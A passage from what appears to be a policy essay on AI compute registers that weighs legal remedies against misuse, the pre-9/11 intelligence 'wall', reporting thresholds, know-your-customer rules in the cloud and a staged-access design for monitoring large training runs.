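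These penalties work best against a leaker acting alone, such as an analyst who helps a friend. They are less likely to deter sharing that senior officials approve, because the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute. An analyst following a department-wide policy probably would not fear prison.

Taxpayers can also sue for damages. The law sets a minimum of $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure, so a taxpayer doesn't have to prove a financial loss. If a court found all 47,289 disclosures to ICE unlawful, the minimum would be about $47 million. But the government owes nothing if its officials made an honest mistake about what the law allowed, and the IRS could argue that they did.

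A company in a compute register would have much less protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and dismissal. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under that law. Companies can normally challenge a disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act instead, but not in most export-control matters. A chip customer might therefore be unable to sue over an illegal disclosure, even if it knew which official was responsible.

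A compute law should create its own right to sue, with a fixed minimum payment and no exemption for companies or foreign customers. It should also let a court order the agency to delete the data, because a large agency can afford to pay damages and keep using it.

### Excluding the evidence

Courts exclude evidence mainly when officials have violated the Constitution. Since the Constitution barely protects names and chip-hours, an improper search of the register would usually break only a statute or an internal rule. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use recordings of a taxpayer that IRS agents had made without the approval their own rules required.

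In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the rule excluding illegally obtained evidence generally does not apply in deportation hearings, because these are civil. So the immigration agency could probably use the names of the language lab's students in its visa cases even if the search had been unconstitutional. To prevent this, a compute law has to ban the evidence from civil and immigration proceedings as well as criminal trials.

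Excluding evidence can let a guilty person go free, which harms the public when the case is serious. The harm is smaller in a visa case based on a chip register, because the agency has other ways to find people who have overstayed.

### Suing over a secret search

A federal court will hear a lawsuit only if the person suing has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Standing is very hard to show when the surveillance is secret.

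In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702. They argued that the government was probably collecting their conversations with clients and sources abroad, and that they had paid for flights to talk in person instead. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending" to give someone standing to sue, and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid something they only fear.

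The government had assured the justices that prosecutors would tell criminal defendants about any such evidence used against them, so someone would be able to challenge the law. Prosecutors were not doing this at the time. The Justice Department changed its practice later that year, which is how Hasbajrami found out about the evidence in his case.

People have sometimes learned from leaks about monitoring that official notices should have disclosed. After Edward Snowden revealed an order for all of Verizon's call records, an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the American Civil Liberties Union could sue because it was a Verizon customer.

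A compute customer would be in a better position to challenge a register than Amnesty was to challenge Section 702. A reporting law is public, so a company that rents enough chips knows that the government has a file on it. But the company would not know if someone searched that file improperly, and proving it might not be enough to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses claim damages for the error. By that reasoning, an analyst's illegal look at the company's file might not count as an injury until somebody passed on the names in it.

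Britain makes it easier to bring a case. Its Investigatory Powers Tribunal can assume that a claimant's allegations are true and consider whether the surveillance practice would be lawful, without first making the government confirm them. The campaign groups that challenged MI5 did not have to prove that it held data on them. American courts cannot simply copy this approach because the standing rule comes from the Constitution. Congress can still require notice of searches, which would at least give customers the facts they need to try to establish standing.

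### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of a surveillance law then need a majority to keep it, rather than opponents needing one to repeal it, so opponents can demand changes in return for their votes.

Sunset clauses have sometimes led to real reviews. Parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed soon after the September 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made most of them permanent in March 2006, but the law that did so also ordered the audit of national security letters. The NSA's authority to obtain phone records from companies expired in 2020 after its poor results became known, and Congress has not revived it.

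The record of Section 702 is less encouraging. In 2012 Congress renewed it for five years without changes, after the Senate rejected every amendment put to a vote. Six months later, Snowden's leaks gave the public its first detailed account of how the government was using the law. The 2018 renewal added a court-order requirement that the FBI then ignored. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, but supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the resulting figures, according to CyberScoop's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)*.

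Congressional leaders can also limit the debate. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* accuses them of repeatedly putting forward renewal bills in 2026 that nobody could amend. Sledge reports that after the law lapsed that June, some senior Democrats wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over. Senator Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, said he had never felt so close to real reform. The lapse gave reformers leverage, but Congress has not yet passed a warrant rule.

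A sunset clause is weakest when the official who holds the power can also renew that power. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended the first emergency declared under the Act, over the 1979 Iran hostage crisis, every year since. The 2024 proposal for identity checks on cloud customers relies on an emergency declared under the same Act, so the emergency's yearly expiry date provides little review.

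Only a vote in Congress should be able to renew the power to keep a compute register. The auditor should publish a report at least six months before the vote, with the number of searches, the breaches found and the smuggling cases the register helped to solve. If the power lapses, officials should have to delete the records within a fixed period, except those in open cases.

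## What do narrow limits cost?

Limits that protect innocent customers can also protect smugglers, who benefit just as much from a high reporting threshold or a slow warrant process. Lu recommends restricting reports to objective figures, but concedes that monitoring may become less useful as regulators receive less information. The easiest figures to collect are also not always the best indicators of danger.

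The main historical test is the "wall" between American intelligence and criminal investigators before the attacks of September 2001. The wall did real damage, but mostly because officials thought the rules were stricter than they were.

### The case for wider monitoring

A customer who knows the reporting threshold can split a large project into parts that each stay below it. Egan and Heim point out that when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their payments, which Congress later made a crime. The rule achieved little in its first decade or so because regulators did not enforce it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to many more reports, but also to more evasion.

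In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue for much wider monitoring. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that could stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. They fear that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI, and cite a forecast that leading companies might cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027. Testing a finished model may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, so they want governments to be able to stop the training itself.

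Under the plan, only customers above a threshold would have to prove their identity and describe their project. But compute providers would "log all access and usage patterns" and tie them to individual users. An international body would record the owners, location and declared use of every advanced chip from the factory onwards. Inspectors could make surprise visits to data centres.

If the danger is as great as the plan's proponents believe, logging cloud use is a minor burden by comparison, but logging every customer may not help much. A project split across accounts still has to pay for the same total chip-hours, so providers could look for common owners among their larger accounts. Records of a student renting one chip for an afternoon would add almost nothing. The plan also sets no deletion date for the logs or limits on their use for other purposes.

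*Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) makes a more modest case, for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in the cloud. It is a letter in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Its main example is Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents, so the government is probably missing other cases.

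The letter also argues that KYC rules would not amount to mass surveillance. Providers would verify who their customers are and share that information with the government, but officials would not see what customers store or run. The fellow argues that banks already do something similar without anyone regarding it as surveillance of customers' finances.

That answer is fair for content but less convincing for names, because an immigration agency can use a list of who rents computing power even without the files. The banking comparison also shows how expensive such a system can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

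The Shenzhen case shows a drawback of size thresholds, since a threshold high enough to exempt most universities might have exempted this one. Egan and Heim find that acceptable because they don't consider a Chinese organisation using a small number of advanced chips a strategic concern in itself. Exporting physical chips is riskier than providing cloud access, because a buyer can combine the chips into a large cluster and the seller cannot get them back, whereas a cloud provider can cut off access at any time.

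### Do better training methods make thresholds obsolete?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that this would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a moderate pace. A model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24 five years later, roughly what the language lab in the earlier example used in six weeks.

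Whether the threshold should then fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to find the most advanced models may not need to fall, because developers tend to use the savings to train larger models. Egan and Heim reported in 2023 that the compute used in training was doubling every six to twelve months. A threshold meant to find every model with a particular dangerous ability has to keep falling, and monitoring will eventually reach ordinary university labs.

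Efficiency gains since 2025 therefore weaken thresholds for the second aim much more than for the first. Even so, it would not be sensible to keep lowering the threshold to cover even the smallest user who could train a model with a dangerous ability. At some point, so many customers can train such a model that their bills no longer help officials find the dangerous customers. Governments would then do better to restrict something scarcer, such as the materials for a biological weapon. Egan and Heim add that the threshold could also rise if society became better at coping with a given ability.

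Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to change thresholds quickly, and they cite the European Commission's power to do so without full parliamentary approval. They suggest lowering the threshold when a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. That is better than relying on an official's sense of danger, but each reduction brings more people under monitoring. A good compromise would let the regulator raise the threshold alone but require the legislature to approve any reduction, with the test results published beforehand.

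### The wall before September 2001

The wall began as a protection for civil liberties. In the 1970s, congressional investigators revealed that the FBI had spied on domestic dissidents and political figures, including Martin Luther King. Congress responded in 1978 with FISA, which required officials to get the surveillance court's approval before monitoring foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. Officials had to show that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent, and to certify that "the purpose" of the monitoring was to gather foreign intelligence.

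Judges worried that prosecutors would use FISA to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. Several courts therefore held that intelligence had to be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. If a judge decided that prosecution had become the main purpose, the government could lose both the surveillance order and the evidence.

This risk alarmed Justice Department lawyers in 1994, when the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors many times during the investigation. The following year, Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for such contacts, and other restrictions followed.

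| Restriction | What it covered | How officials extended it |
|---|---|---|
| Reno's procedures, July 1995 | Contacts between FBI intelligence investigators and prosecutors | The department's intelligence lawyers decided what agents could share, a role the procedures had not given them |
| Surveillance court orders, from December 1999 | Material from certain surveillance related to Osama bin Laden | The FBI applied the restrictions to unrelated surveillance |
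| NSA warnings on reports, from December 1999 | A few reports that might have drawn on FISA material | The NSA put the warnings on all its bin Laden reports, and later on all its counterterrorism reports |

*Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, compares the rules with what officials did. Reno's procedures required the FBI to tell prosecutors about evidence of a significant federal crime, and restricted only the advice that prosecutors could give in return. They did not cover information sharing among FBI agents.

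In practice, officials shared much less information. *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, says the intelligence lawyers threatened to stop presenting the FBI's surveillance requests to the court unless they controlled the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper". In 1997 a working group considered having Reno restate the rules, but decided there was little point in repeating them. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that officials were still not sharing information as the procedures intended.

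The consequences became serious in the summer of 2001. On 11 June an FBI analyst showed surveillance photographs to New York agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. One of the men pictured was Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would take part in the September attacks. The agents asked why the men had been under surveillance. The analyst had read NSA reports that would have helped, but they carried the warning, so she said the wall prevented her from answering. She could have asked permission to share them. A CIA analyst in the room knew more, and his information carried no such warning, but he did not volunteer it.

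In late August the FBI learned that al-Mihdhar was in the United States. A Cole investigator asked to join the search, but the same analyst told him that only intelligence agents could take part. The NSA had already given her permission to share its reports with criminal investigators. Grewe concluded that no law prevented the investigator from receiving the information and using it to look for al-Mihdhar.

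The FBI made a similar mistake over Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom immigration officers arrested that August. Agents in Minneapolis suspected he planned to hijack an aircraft, and they wanted to search his laptop. Headquarters told them not to open a criminal investigation, because it feared this would make the surveillance court less willing to approve a FISA search. Neither the law nor Reno's procedures prohibited a parallel criminal case. Headquarters then decided it had too little evidence of a foreign connection to seek the FISA search, and nobody reconsidered a criminal warrant.

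### Bad law or bad reading?

Critics of the Commission put more of the blame on judges. In the column *9/11*, Taylor calls the court rulings a "judicially created maze" and says the 1995 restrictions were meant to guide investigators through it. A former official argues on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the surveillance court enforced the wall aggressively and that the Commission did not highlight this. The Commission was also in an awkward position because one of its members, Jamie Gorelick, had overseen the drafting of the 1995 procedures.

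Misreading of the rules and excessive caution explain most of what went wrong in the summer of 2001, although an unclear legal test had encouraged both. Agents had good reason to be nervous, because by late 2000 the surveillance court had found repeated errors in the FBI's applications and made staff sign a form acknowledging the restrictions before they could see FISA material. But Grewe's study records the court's orders in detail, and none of them covered the information about al-Mihdhar.

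In October 2001, Congress changed the test through the Patriot Act, so that foreign intelligence needed to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The surveillance court continued to restrict prosecutors' role, and in 2002 it required the government to invite the intelligence lawyers to meetings between the FBI and prosecutors. The government appealed to a special review court, which had never heard a case.

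The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review overturned those restrictions in *In re: Sealed Case* (2002), finding that neither FISA nor the Constitution required them. The court called it "quite puzzling" that the Justice Department had read FISA, a 1978 law, so narrowly. The law's definition of foreign intelligence included evidence of spying and terrorism, so prosecuting a spy was one way to serve an intelligence purpose. The court traced the stricter test to a 1980 decision about surveillance from before FISA existed.

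The American Civil Liberties Union and a defence lawyers' association had argued that the Constitution required the primary-purpose test. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the review court held that the new test did not violate the Fourth Amendment. The change made cooperation easier, but it also let prosecutors help direct surveillance that did not have to meet the usual standard for a criminal warrant. The FBI's later searches for protesters and political donors show that loose rules have drawbacks too.

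### Rules that staff can follow

A compute law could repeat the mistakes that led to the wall. The primary-purpose test made officials guess how a judge would later see their motives. A list of permitted uses, like the one in the strong purpose clause proposed earlier, is easier to follow. If the list includes both investigating and prosecuting smuggling, nobody has to decide which is the primary purpose.

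That clause also covers "conclusions drawn from" the register, so export investigators might treat everything they know about a customer as register data. Something similar happened at the NSA, which began labelling all its bin Laden reports because it found it too hard to tell which ones drew on restricted material. To prevent this, the registrar should mark each record when it leaves the register, and the law should state that information from other sources can still be shared freely.

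Fear of punishment can also make staff too cautious, so the criminal penalties and loss of access discussed earlier should apply to people who knowingly break the rules, not to an analyst who asks for advice and follows it. Staff also need someone who can answer their questions quickly, perhaps within a day. Auditors should count wrongly refused requests as well as improper searches, because an agency criticized only for sharing too much will start to withhold information it should share.

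### The case for not building it

Some people would draw the opposite lesson from this history, that a legislature should not build a monitoring system it cannot keep narrow. The wartime use of census data and the transfer of tax records to immigration officials both support this view. In each case the government already held the data when it found a new use for them, and the people affected could not take them back.

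Lu similarly objects that a duty to build encryption backdoors would be "far too broad and potentially ineffective". Egan and Heim support identity checks for the largest customers but reject monitoring the compute behind every AI model, which "would capture too much information to be useful". These objections concern effectiveness as well as privacy, so they also apply to the universal logs in the Pause Button plan.

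The best reply is that governments without good records may take cruder measures. The June 2026 directive on foreign nationals, for example, led Anthropic to switch two models off for everyone. Egan and Heim make a similar argument about cloud computing, preferring targeted checks to a complete ban on Chinese customers. A lack of information also harms companies that wrongly lose access because officials cannot tell them from smugglers.

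This reply works well for identity checks on large customers, because compute providers already hold most of the information and can keep it themselves. It is a much weaker defence of a central register of every chip and its user, which would give a new source of information to any agency that could get into it. Exception reports might catch most of the smugglers that a register would, so Congress should at least try them first.

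### Staged access

One way to ease the conflict is to collect little information at first and require a separate decision before officials can learn more. Egan and Heim's scheme partly does this, since providers would run fuller identity checks only on customers approaching the threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Al Ramiah and colleagues take as a model, also has stages. Countries make yearly declarations about relevant facilities, and a member that suspects cheating can request a surprise inspection.

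A staged system for large training runs might work as follows:

| Stage | What opens it | What officials receive | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | A customer rents advanced chips | Nothing; the provider counts the chip-hours | Nobody |
| Notice | The total crosses the threshold | A case number, the dates and the amount of compute | Nobody; the notice is automatic |
| Identity | The provider's checks leave a specific question about the owner or the job | The customer's name, owners and stated purpose | The registrar, on written reasons |
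| Inspection | Evidence of a particular violation | Relevant code, files or access to the site | A judge, by warrant |

If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the language lab would stay far below it and remain at the first stage. A well-known AI company might reach the second stage several times a year and go no further. Crossing the threshold would not be evidence of wrongdoing, since any company that trains a large enough model will cross it.

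The extra approvals would rarely cause a harmful delay. On the earlier figures, a company with 25,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. If the provider began its checks at the halfway point, officials would have about 58 days to resolve any questions, which is plenty even if a registrar took a week over a difficult request. But a cyberattack using rented servers can be over in hours, so responding to one would require the emergency procedure described earlier.

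Staged access does not stop customers from splitting a project across accounts or providers. To detect this, providers would have to add up each owner's use across accounts and check with one another for large customers they share, which they can do without exchanging full customer lists. The law could also punish customers who split their work to avoid a report, but it would need to require proof of intent, because many companies use several providers to save money or guard against outages.

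Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which each chip could perform only a fixed amount of computing before its owner needed a new licence. A regulator could approve most renewals automatically and investigate only the unusual ones. Licensing would be much harder to ignore than a reporting rule. But an official could also shut down a newspaper's computers by refusing it a licence, a power that ordinary monitoring does not give the government.

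For that reason, a staged system should begin with reports that providers produce from their customers' bills. If officials later want a lower threshold or control over the chips themselves, they should have to show the legislature which violations the existing stages missed.
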